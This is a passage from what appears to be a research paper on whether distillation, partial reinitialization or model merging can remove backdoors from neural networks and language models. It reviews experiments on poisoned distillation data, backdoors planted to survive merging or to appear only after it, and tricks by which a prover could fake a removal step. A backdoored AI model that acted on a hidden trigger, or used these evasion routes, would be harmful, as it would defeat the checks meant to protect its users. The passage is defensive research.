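A student that starts from its own random weights does not share θ_0 with the teacher, so the calculation no longer applies. The direction in which the teacher's weights moved has no particular meaning in the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared initialization is necessary, because the student can turn the small shifts in the teacher's outputs back into the trait only if it has the same internal structures that produced them.

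Several experiments fit this view. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student from the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from Nemotron, a different model family, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models through number sequences in either direction.

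Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion after a much larger set of runs. They gave small language models a preference for one animal, then trained students on number sequences those models generated. They counted a student as affected if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. With Pythia models, 97% of students were affected when teacher and student were the same model, and 19% were affected when the two had different starting weights and were pre-trained on their data in a different order.

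The effect was also usually much smaller. Among affected students, the median rise in probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points for different starting weights and data order, although the largest rise in the second group was 61.1 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

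Differences in origin mattered less when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer was fairly direct, because words related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as in an untrained copy. A student can learn that from the probabilities whatever its initialization. When the team left the animal names out of the loss, transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared.

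These experiments tested simple preferences, mostly in very small models, and none tested a backdoor. A trait that depends on a trigger is probably harder to pass on than a general liking for bears. A different initialization therefore seems likely to reduce the risk considerably, especially with sampled text, but we can no longer claim that it prevents every kind of trait from being passed on.

In the probability-matching experiments, Pythia models that had completed only 2,000 of their 143,000 pre-training steps acquired almost no preference from fully trained teachers. The ability to acquire one appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A randomly initialized network might also acquire almost none at first. But distillation would train it into a capable language model on the same teacher's outputs, so this protection might last for only a small part of the run.

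### Where the student comes from

All the language-model students in these studies had at least some pre-training before distillation began. The experiments therefore test whether a backdoor spreads to an existing model during a short stage of further training. None tests distillation into a randomly initialized language model.

Using a pre-trained student is far cheaper, but it moves the problem. Let φ_0 be the student's starting weights. The execution statement becomes:

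θ' = P(θ, φ_0, D, r)

Here θ is the teacher and θ' is the finished student. The equation restricts the origin of φ_0 no more than that of θ. In the extreme case, an attacker who produces the proof could set φ_0 equal to θ. The student would then match the teacher from the start, L_prob would be zero, and training would change nothing. The attacker could release the backdoored model and truthfully prove that distillation had run.

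A pre-trained student from another company avoids this trick but may already contain a backdoor. Distilling the teacher into it on trigger-free data is a kind of clean fine-tuning, which often leaves existing backdoors in place. The student would therefore need a proved origin. Requiring it to have a different base model from the teacher's is also a sensible precaution against subliminal learning, and a proved training history would show whether the two share one.

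For a truly fresh student, the statement can be much simpler. The procedure derives the starting weights from the random seed:

φ_0 = Init(r)

If the student is a fresh network, the proof covers it from its initial weights to its final ones, and the suspect weights affect it only through the teacher's outputs. A student made by adding noise to the suspect weights is an intermediate case, closer to partial reinitialization. Proof of the finished student's origin would still not be fully reassuring, because a teacher of unproved origin supplied most of its training signal.

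### What a truly fresh student would need

A randomly initialized network has to learn grammar, facts and programming languages entirely during distillation. A few thousand or a few hundred thousand examples may be enough to adjust a pre-trained student, but a fresh one would need an amount of data closer to that used in pre-training. Probability matching should reduce the amount needed, but it also passes on more of what the teacher contains.

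Compute would grow accordingly. Besides training the student, the developer has to run the teacher on all the data to obtain probabilities, or have it write the text one token at a time. The proof would have to cover this work too, so it would run into the same problem of length that makes full pre-training impractical to prove.

The student would also lose some ability. It learns only from the teacher's outputs on the prompts used, so a skill that those prompts never exercise will probably not transfer. Distillation does not distinguish a rare skill from a backdoor, because the teacher produces both only on unusual inputs. A developer who widens the range of prompts to preserve rare skills also makes it more likely that some prompts contain the trigger.

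Larger distillation datasets are more likely to contain the trigger. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs naturally in one document in a million. A set of 3,000 prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of containing it. A set of 250 million documents would contain it about 250 times, and a teacher with a reliable backdoor would show the planted behaviour most of those times. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested. The comparison is rough because they designed their documents for that purpose, but it suggests that we cannot assume a large distillation run will be free of triggers.

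The risk is higher still if the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, because those pages may still be online and a developer who collects new web text for distillation could collect them again. The developer cannot filter out the trigger without knowing what it is. Having the suspect teacher generate the prompts wouldn't help much either, because an attacker who controlled its training could have taught it to produce the trigger occasionally.

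For a general-purpose language model, these requirements undercut the case for distillation as a short, provable last stage. A developer able to train a fresh network at this scale, and to prove that training, could train a model of proved origin without the suspect teacher. Distillation would still be worthwhile if it reached a useful level of ability with much less data than ordinary pre-training, but the experiments on pre-trained students do not show that it does.

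Proved distillation into a fresh network is more realistic for small models that do narrow tasks. Ma and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with 3 to 11 million parameters, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues built their proof system for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that size it looks feasible, at least if the run is short.

### A clean teacher does not make the data safe

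The experiments of Ma and colleagues also show that distillation can create a backdoor that the teacher never had. Their threat model assumes a clean teacher, a randomly initialized student and an attacker who can tamper only with the distillation data, by adding images with labels of the attacker's choice. The student's loss combines ordinary labels with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − λ) L_label + λ τ² KL

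L_label penalizes wrong labels, KL is the divergence between the two models' softened outputs, and λ sets the balance between these terms. A higher λ makes the student follow the teacher more closely, which protected well against conventional poisoning, in which the attacker adds a trigger to images and changes their labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as λ rose from 0 to 1, because the clean teacher ignored the trigger and the student copied the teacher.

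Poisoned images made specifically for distillation defeated this protection. The ASR stayed above roughly 80% even when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. When the attacker replaced only 10% of the images in one class, about 1% of the training set, the ASR was still about 75%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 75% regardless of the share of poisoned images, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Using a smaller student didn't stop the attack either.

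These results cover only image classifiers, with one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models. But a removal stage is more vulnerable in one respect, because the teacher itself may be backdoored. If the prover is an attacker who knows the trigger and chooses the distillation data, they would not need specially made examples. They could include ordinary-looking prompts that contain the trigger, let the teacher answer them, and train the student on the answers, which would teach it the backdoor directly.

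Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the prompts, and the developer should commit to them before distillation starts. Outsiders could inspect a few thousand published prompts, but they could hardly inspect the data used to train a language model from scratch.

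## How many weights must be reinitialized to remove a backdoor?

A student that starts from random weights has to relearn everything, which makes distillation too long to prove for a general-purpose language model. As a compromise, the developer can reinitialize only part of the suspect model, overwriting some of its weights with random values, which damages the model, and then training it until it works again. This procedure ranges from ordinary fine-tuning, where the developer overwrites no weights, to distillation into a fresh network, where the developer overwrites all of them and trains the result to imitate the original model.

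One formula covers the whole range. For each weight w, the developer draws a random value n and computes:

w' = (1 − m) w + m n

The main forms of reinitialization differ in how they set m:

- Resetting the last layers means that m is 1 for every weight in those layers and 0 elsewhere.
- Resetting a random share of each layer means that m is 1 for randomly chosen weights and 0 for the rest.
- Mixing in noise means that m is the same fraction for every weight, so each one keeps part of its old value.

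### Resetting the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier, called the head, turns the features that the rest of the network computes into a score for each class. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested whether reinitializing the head removes backdoors from ResNet-18, a standard image network. With ten classes, the head has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights.

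The experiments focused on attacks that poison few training images, because ordinary fine-tuning mostly worked when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the images and mostly failed at 5% or less. The table shows average results for four attacks on CIFAR-10, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Treatment | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Train only the head, no reset | 90.9% | 94.4% |
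| Train all weights, no reset | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Reset the head, train all weights | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Reset the head, freeze it, train the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |

The last two treatments reset the same weights, but one left an ASR more than three times as high as the other because the training that followed was different. At low poisoning rates, the network gave triggered images nearly the same features as clean images of the attacker's chosen class. A trainable new head can learn from those features to assign both kinds of image to that class again. Freezing the random head forces the rest of the network to change its features to fit the head.

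Feature shift tuning, the method that Min and colleagues finally propose, resets the head and then pushes it away from its old values. If w is the new head, w_old the original one and θ the other weights, the method solves:

min_{θ,w} L(θ, w) + λ w · w_old, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

L is the loss on clean labelled images. λ scales the second term, which is smallest when the new head points in the opposite direction from the old one. Fixing the length of w stops the optimizer from lowering this term indefinitely by making the new head larger.

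Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. Resetting the head and training all weights without the push left the average ASR at 43.9%. The ASR of one of the attacks, an adaptive one that deliberately mixes clean and triggered features, fell from 83.0% to 1.4%. Accuracy dropped more for a larger pre-trained network on Tiny-ImageNet, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

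Feature shift tuning did less well in a later independent benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues. Its ASR was slightly lower than that of plain fine-tuning, but it was worse at restoring the correct answer on triggered images. If a model still misclassifies those images because of the trigger, the trigger still affects it, even if it no longer gives the attacker's answer. The benchmark used Min and colleagues' published settings and included cases with as few as two clean images per class. Better settings might have helped, but a developer who cannot measure the ASR has no good way to find them.

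Choosing the right layers is also difficult. VGG-19's classifier has several layers, and resetting only the last one failed to remove the backdoors. The method worked only when Min and colleagues applied it to the whole classifier. In a language model, the last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so rebuilding it takes far more data than rebuilding a head for ten classes. A backdoor that changes the tone or language of an answer also affects many tokens at once, and the link between trigger and behaviour may lie much earlier in the network.

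### Resetting a random share of each layer

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, spread the reset over the whole network. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Copy the suspect model. The original becomes the teacher and the copy becomes the student.
2. For each layer l of the student, choose a share δ_l of the weights at random and replace them with fresh random values.
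3. Run teacher and student on clean images, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

The images need no labels, because the teacher's outputs take their place. In ResNet-18, the share of weights reset in each layer, δ_l, was 1% in the first layer and rose in stages to 27% in the last blocks, with 10% in the head. In total, about a fifth of all weights were reset, most of them late in the network.

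The researchers tested six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each, and gave each defence 2,500 clean images. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning also received the correct labels for those images. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign images.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, accuracy | GTSRB, ASR | GTSRB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.3% | 92.0% | 54.9% | 99.8% |
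| Fine-pruning | 22.6% | 92.3% | 51.8% | 99.7% |
| Reset and imitation | 3.7% | 91.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

These results do not isolate the effect of the reset, because fine-tuning also uses labels instead of the teacher's outputs. Pang and colleagues report no run of the imitation step without a reset, but such a run would have changed almost nothing, since an unmodified copy already matches its teacher. The method therefore needs the reset, but judging how much the reset contributes would require a comparison with a reset followed by training on labels.

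The effect of resetting about 20% of the weights depended on which layers were reset. Resetting an equal share of every layer left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.9% and an accuracy of 91.4%. Resetting more of the early layers left an ASR of 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 86.3%. Those layers detect basic visual features that the student could not easily rebuild from a few thousand images. Resetting more of the late layers gave the 3.7% and 91.6% in the table. A developer without the trigger can still choose a layout by measuring accuracy, and here the most accurate layout also removed most of the backdoor.

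### How recovery can restore the backdoor

Reinitializing weights leaves the model too damaged to use until it is retrained. The retraining determines which behaviours return, and training on the outputs of a teacher model that may itself contain the backdoor can restore the behaviour that the reset erased.

Pang and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the poisoning rate of the training data. For a backdoor triggered by a small patch, their method left an attack success rate of 3.0% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but 19.3% at a rate of 20%. Fine-tuning on correct labels left 6.8% at the 20% poisoning rate. They suggest that heavy poisoning biased the teacher towards the attacker's chosen class even on clean images, and that the student learned this bias from it.

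The recovery data mattered even more. When the team repaired CIFAR-10 models using images from other collections, the average ASR was 10% to 18%, and some backdoors largely survived:

- With traffic-sign images, a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the picture kept an ASR of 83.9%.
- With images from Tiny-ImageNet, a backdoor triggered by faint random noise kept an ASR of 61.8%.

Adding more of the unrelated photographs raised the attack success rate for three of the attacks. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of the images happened to contain patterns similar to the triggers, which made the teacher produce the planted behaviour and the student copy it.

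Giving the student only the teacher's top choice for each image, which reveals less than the full probabilities, made little difference to the average ASR. It fell from 3.7% to 2.8% with CIFAR-10 images and rose from 15.3% to 16.5% with Tiny-ImageNet. These results may not carry over to language models, where Mansurov and colleagues found a much larger advantage for sampled text over probabilities.

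A developer could avoid the suspect teacher by repairing the model with ordinary training on trusted text. This would prevent the backdoor from returning through the teacher, but it would not remove the part that survives in the weights the developer kept. It would probably also take more training.

### Mixing every weight with noise

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply partial reinitialization to language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, but they test it on unwanted capabilities, not backdoors. They aim to make unlearning last, which it mostly did not in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues.

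Their method first suppresses the capability with an existing unlearning technique. It then damages a copy of the suppressed model and trains the copy to match the outputs of the undamaged one. If θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, the damaged weights are:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ + α β N

The mixing coefficient α, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much of each old weight is removed, and the noise scale β sets how much noise replaces it. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh random network.

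The toy backdoor unit from the discussion of latent adversarial training, v · max(0, u · h − b), illustrates the formula. As before, u = (3, 4), b = 10 and a clean prompt gives h = (1, 0). Here v = 1 and a triggered prompt gives h = (2.2, 1.6). The noise scale is β = 0.1, and the noise is (1, −1) for u, 0 for b and −1 for v.

| | Original | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (3, 4) | (2.42, 3.18) | (0.68, 0.72) |
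| b | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Output, clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, triggered prompt | 3.00 | 1.88 | 0.08 |

At α = 0.2 the unit keeps 63% of its effect, so the backdoor may well still work. At α = 0.8 it keeps less than 3%. At both strengths the unit stays off for the clean prompt, so recovery on such prompts does not change the remaining effect. Recovery does return the rest of the network to full strength, which makes the remaining effect relatively weak. In a real model, later layers also change during recovery and might amplify that effect. An attacker who expected a particular α could also try to plant a backdoor strong enough to survive that much weakening.

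### How much compute does lasting removal take?

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments on small models they had pre-trained themselves. They tried to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic. To test each result, they trained the model on the removed skill for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and counted only the fastest recovery.

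One of their experiments shows why the starting weights matter. They trained both the bilingual model and a randomly initialized student to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, until each agreed with it almost perfectly. When they taught Korean to both, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the random student learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen the language. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs while one retains a hidden skill in its weights.

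Partial noise gave intermediate results. With the noise scale β fixed at 0.1, a higher α made the skill harder to relearn but also lengthened the recovery. Recovery ended when the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the skills to be kept or had completed one pass over the pre-training data. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, but α had to be at least 0.55 for arithmetic. The noise scale mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

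At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute that retraining used. That is a saving for a developer who would otherwise retrain, but it is discouraging for a proved stage, which is no longer short if it takes more than half as long as pre-training. A smaller α shortens the stage but leaves more of the old model.

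Lee and colleagues also tried a short recovery on Gemma-2-2B, a model released by Google, with α = 0.25, no added noise, and recovery data equal to 0.015% of the original pre-training corpus. Hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security became harder to relearn, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Other unlearning methods balanced lasting removal and general ability similarly well, which the researchers attribute to the short recovery.

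### What carries over to backdoors

Like a suppressed skill, a backdoor can persist in the weights without affecting outputs on ordinary data. Damaging the weights and repairing them on trigger-free data would therefore plausibly weaken a backdoor too, and more damage would plausibly weaken it more.

The comparison is limited, however, because Lee and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove. They first suppressed the unwanted skill using labelled examples of it, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have. The recovery data also included Korean text on which the suppressed teacher performed badly, so the student was directly trained to perform badly at Korean. In their experiments, a poorly suppressed teacher produced a less resistant student.

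The tests also measure different things. Relearning speed measures how much training it takes to bring a skill back, whereas a backdoor is dangerous only if its trigger works on the released model. A backdoor might be easier to remove than a language, because random damage has to break only the link between trigger and behaviour, or harder if the attacker has stored that link in many places.

None of these studies tested partial reinitialization on a backdoored language model. Pang and colleagues and Min and colleagues used image classifiers, and Lee and colleagues used language models without backdoors. A direct test would plant several backdoors in a language model, vary α, repair each copy on trigger-free data and measure the ASR. It would also include a control with the same amount of training but no reset.

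Existing results do not show that resetting any fixed share of weights is sufficient. Resetting 0.05% of a network was nearly enough with one kind of recovery and far from enough with another. An execution proof would therefore have to cover both the reset and the recovery, including the data and the source of the training signal used in recovery. The procedure P would also have to specify α or the share of weights reset in each layer, just as it must specify the perturbation size in latent adversarial training. The random mask must also come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who knew where the backdoor was could search for a mask that missed it.

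## Does merging with a model of proved origin dilute a backdoor?

Mixing noise into a model's weights weakens a backdoor but also damages the model's other abilities, so it then needs long retraining, which could bring the backdoor back. Merging instead mixes in the weights of another trained model. If the two models are compatible, the result works immediately, without retraining. Merging also suits a proved stage because proving a weighted sum takes far less computation than proving training.

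### Averages and task vectors

The simplest way to merge N models with the same architecture is to average each weight:

θ_merged = (1/N) (θ_1 + … + θ_N)

In most merges, all the models are fine-tuned versions of one base model θ_0. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is called a task vector:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_0

The average can then be written as:

θ_merged = θ_0 + (1/N) (τ_1 + … + τ_N)

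The base keeps its full weight, while each task vector shrinks to 1/N of its size. Some merging methods replace 1/N with another factor, λ. With λ = 1, each task vector keeps its full size, which preserves more of what each model learned but does not dilute a backdoor.

Although neural networks are not linear, averaging the weights of two models with a common base approximately averages their behaviour, because the models behave almost linearly along the path between their weights. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that the features in each layer of the merged model are close to the average of the two models' features. If a trigger produces unusual features in only one of the two models, the merged model should therefore have about half of that disturbance, which may or may not be enough to set off the planted behaviour.

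### Merging fine-tuned models

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to propose merging as a defence against backdoors. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They used five backdoors, each with a different kind of trigger. The table gives the ASR for film reviews.

| Trigger | No merge | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models and one clean model | Clean model alone |
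|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The clean model's ASR is above zero because the model also misjudges some of the altered reviews, so its figures are roughly the lowest a defence could reach. The six-model merge averaged 23.1%, close to the clean model's 18.4%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall. Five of the six models had a backdoor, but no two shared the same one.

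On the other three tasks, the six-model merge had average attack success rates of 2.8%, 26.5% and 50.5%, compared with 2.1%, 15.4% and 42.4% for a clean model. Two other, more elaborate merging methods gave similar results.

A removal stage with one proved partner is closer to the merge with one clean model, which left attack success rates of 35% to 66%. The result also depended on the partner's training data. The rare-word trigger still worked 99.5% of the time when the clean partner was trained on a different collection of film reviews, and 78.0% of the time when it was trained on Amazon product reviews. Merging the backdoored model with three clean models trained on different datasets lowered the rate to 13.1%.

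Training length mattered too. A backdoored model trained for nine passes over its data still had an ASR of 67.3% after merging with a clean model trained for three. Dilution therefore depends on how large the attacker's update is compared with the partner's, and the attacker controls how large their own is.

Merging with one clean model worked better in two tests on instruction-following models. The success rate of a backdoor that made a model produce a fixed harmful string fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. For a backdoor that biased a model towards positive judgements, the rate fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. None of the attackers in these 2024 experiments had prepared for merging.

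### When backdoors cancel and when they persist

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, examined merging against stronger attacks. They define a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Adding v to the clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from the backdoored model removes it. This gives a simple way to see what averaging does when several models are compromised. Suppose that N models have backdoor vectors of equal length, and that the cosine similarity between any two of them is c (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). The average then keeps this share of each vector, measured along its own direction:

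(1 + (N − 1) c) / N

Averaging leaves each of five unrelated backdoors (c = 0) with 20% of its strength. Each keeps 76% if c = 0.7 and all of it if c = 1.

Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets, a simple attack that uses a fixed image patch as its trigger, and 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging, a 2024 attack designed to survive merging. Adding a second backdoor vector often strengthened the first, even when the two triggers were in different parts of the image. The effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target classes or came from different tasks. Arora and colleagues' finding that merging several compromised models can remove their backdoors therefore holds only if the backdoors are different enough.

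The team then merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, giving each task vector a weight of one tenth. The models were versions of CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, fine-tuned on one of two image collections. After the merge, BadNets succeeded only 0.2% and 0.3% of the time on the two collections. BadMerging still succeeded 27.3% of the time on one collection and 84.0% on the other, and Pawlak and colleagues' own stronger attack reached 97.2% and nearly 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same as for a merge of ten clean models.

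BadMerging was even more effective when the models had learned different tasks. In a merge of six such models, its ASR was 99.9% on both collections. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to the low similarity between the task vectors, so the clean models interfere less with the backdoor.

They trace BadMerging's persistence to the base model. BadMerging's triggers exploit weaknesses already in the base, so they work to some extent on the base itself and still worked when every merged model was clean. Fixed-patch triggers had no effect unless the merge included a backdoored model. Diluting the suspect model's task vector cannot fully remove a vulnerability that is partly in the base.

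Pawlak and colleagues propose defending against an unknown backdoor by subtracting the vector of a known one during the merge, hoping that the two overlap. In one version, subtracting the vector of a white-square trigger lowered BadMerging's ASR from 27.3% to 20.7% and from 84.0% to 66.8%. A stronger subtraction lowered the rates to 11.1% and 50.7%, but also reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points. They describe the method as a simple baseline, and the results cover only image models.

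### A backdoor in the shared base

The central case for an unproved base model follows directly from the averaging formula. Let two models be A = θ_0 + a and B = θ_0 + b, where a and b are their fine-tuning updates. Their average is:

(A + B) / 2 = θ_0 + (a + b) / 2

A backdoor in θ_0 keeps its full weight, and merging more models with the same base doesn't change that.

The toy backdoor unit v · max(0, u · h − b), where v and b are again the unit's own weight and threshold, shows why the base matters. Its values were u = (3, 4), b = 10 and v = 1, and a triggered prompt gave h = (2.2, 1.6) and an output of 3. If the unit is in the base and both developers fine-tune on trigger-free data, neither changes it. The average of their models therefore contains the same unit, and its output on the triggered prompt is still 3.

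Now suppose that only model A has the backdoor and the same unit in B is unused, with all its values at zero. Averaging gives u = (1.5, 2), b = 5 and v = 0.5. The triggered output falls to 0.75, a quarter of its original value, because merging halves both the signal entering the unit and the weight on its output.

In a real model, fine-tuning may disturb a backdoor in the base, and the merged model would retain some of that disturbance. But the fine-tuning would then cause most of the effect, and merging would add little.

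Arora and colleagues tested one attack that plants a backdoor in BERT's pre-trained weights before clean fine-tuning, and merging neutralized the backdoor. The other models in that merge descended from the original, clean BERT, so the backdoor was not in a shared base. The closest evidence for the shared-base argument is Pawlak and colleagues' finding that some triggers worked on merges of clean models, although nobody had planted the weaknesses those triggers exploited. Neither team planted a backdoor in a base and then merged several models descended from it. Such an experiment would show how often ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact.

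A developer could easily misuse merging by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model, proving each fine-tuning run and the averaging step, and claiming that this dilutes any backdoor. All the proofs would be valid, but a backdoor in the open-weight model could still have its full effect. The partner model therefore needs a proof covering all of its training from initialization, which rules out an unproved shared base.

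### Partners with separate pre-training

If the suspect model's base is unproved, a partner of proved origin must have had its own pre-training. Plain averaging of two such models usually destroys their abilities, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different positions. For example, consider a network with two neurons that returns its input unchanged:

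f(x) = 1 · max(0, 1 · x) + (−1) · max(0, (−1) · x)

In network A, the first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so it also returns x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

Alignment methods try to solve this problem by reordering B's neurons to match A's before averaging. In the example, swapping B's two neurons makes the average return x again. But two language models pre-trained separately are not reordered copies of each other. They may have learned different features, in which case many neurons have no good match. If the models have different numbers of layers or neurons, some weights have no counterpart.

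Alignment can therefore reduce the damage but may not leave a usable language model. If it did, it would probably also weaken a backdoor, because it would pair the suspect model's backdoor neurons with unrelated neurons in the partner. But a developer would probably have to repair the merged model with further training, as after partial reinitialization. The proof would have to cover that training too, which would remove much of the savings from merging.

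The experiments by Arora et al. and Pawlak et al. don't show whether this would work, because the models they merged shared an architecture and a pre-trained starting point, apart from the deliberate tampering with BERT. Pawlak et al. also caution that adding task vectors works only under conditions that depend on model size and the amount of pre-training.

### A suspect model built on a proved base

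Merging makes more sense when the suspect model descends from a base of proved origin. Let θ_0 now be that proved base, s the unproved update that turned it into the suspect model, and p the proved update of the partner. If the suspect model has weight α in the merge, the result is:

θ' = θ_0 + α s + (1 − α) p

Only s can contain a backdoor planted during the unproved training, and merging scales s down to α s. The developer can do this without a separate partner by merging the suspect model with its own base (p = 0), which only scales down the unproved update.

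The same scaling also weakens any useful skills in s, and a developer without the trigger cannot reliably choose α. Plain averaging involves no random choices, but the verifier would have to fix α in advance, because a value close to 1 leaves the model almost unchanged. The verifier would also have to check the proof of the partner's origin.

It is also unclear how often anyone would need such a merge. A developer whose proved model is already as capable as the suspect one can release the proved model on its own. In Arora and colleagues' tests on the fixed-string backdoor, for example, the clean model beat the merged model on all four benchmarks. On the one that tests predicting a passage's last word, the clean model scored 61.8%, the merged model 55.5% and the backdoored model 50.0%.

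A developer who produced the update s by fine-tuning can prove that fine-tuning directly, because it is short. That leaves updates from someone else that add a skill the developer cannot reproduce, perhaps because the training data are private.

Gaining a skill is a realistic reason to merge. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged Llama-3.1-8B with versions specialized in coding and in other languages. Its score on a coding benchmark rose from 69.4% to 78.3%, about the same as the coding specialist's 78.0%. Their default setting adds task vectors at full weight, so a developer who used it to keep the whole skill would also keep the whole backdoor.

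Merging also requires both models to have the same architecture. For now, a proved model would probably have to be small, so it could not be used to dilute a backdoor in a large suspect model.

### Backdoors that appear on merging

Some backdoors work only after someone merges the model. Chen and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which several apparently harmless models form a backdoored one when merged, and they show that one compromised model is enough. Before merging, the compromised model refused every harmful request in their test set, with or without the trigger. After a full-weight merge with one ordinary fine-tuned model, the attack success rate was 92.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 86.7% for Gemma-2-9B and 95.8% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

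These rates come from 120 harmful requests that contained the trigger. A keyword check classified each answer as compliance or refusal, so a vague answer could count as a success. Under a stricter check, which counted an answer only if another language model classified it as harmful, the rates were 79.2%, 72.5% and 83.3%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the averaging defence of Arora and colleagues. The table compares it with full-weight merging on the keyword measure. The number of models includes the compromised one. The full-weight results are for Qwen-3.5-9B, but the model in the averaging test is not named.

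| Models merged | Averaged, with trigger | Full weight, with trigger | Full weight, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Averaging had little effect on the backdoor until the compromised model's share fell to a quarter, and removed it only at a sixth. An even merge with one proved partner gives the suspect model a share of one half, at which the attack worked 91.7% of the time. Reducing its share to a sixth would also discard five sixths of its useful update. Chen and colleagues did not optimize their attack for low shares and suggest that an attacker could, so even a sixth may not be safe.

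At full weight, the backdoor survived merges of up to seven models. With six or seven, the merged model also began to answer harmful requests without the trigger, so safety training had partly or almost completely stopped working.

Testing the suspect model before the merge would not reveal this kind of backdoor, even to someone who knew the trigger. Tests of the merged model could be misleading too. Adding the compromised model to a merge of Llama models raised the score on a standard safety benchmark from 73.8% to 83.3%, so an outcome proof on that benchmark would have made the compromised merge look safer than the merge without it.

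Pruning 10% of the compromised Qwen-3.5-9B model's weights before merging reduced the ASR after merging to 0% under all three merging methods tested, and so did CROW. But one pass of safety fine-tuning on 200 examples activated the model's dormant backdoor, raising the ASR from 0% to 95.8% before any merge. A separate run on Llama, with 1,000 general instructions and a lower learning rate, did not activate the backdoor.

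The order of the steps changed the result. When Chen and colleagues merged first, the same safety fine-tuning lowered the ASR to between 3% and 25%. Pruning and CROW now failed under one of the three merging methods, leaving ASRs of 81.7% and 89.2%. A developer who combines merging with another treatment would therefore have to specify the order in the procedure P. Without it, a proof that both steps ran would be little evidence that the backdoor was removed.

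## Is a backdoor gone when its trigger stops working?

Most claims that a backdoor has been removed are based on a low attack success rate (ASR), which shows only that a particular trigger fails on a particular set of weights. For example, Chen and colleagues' compromised model had an ASR of 0% until brief safety fine-tuning activated its backdoor.

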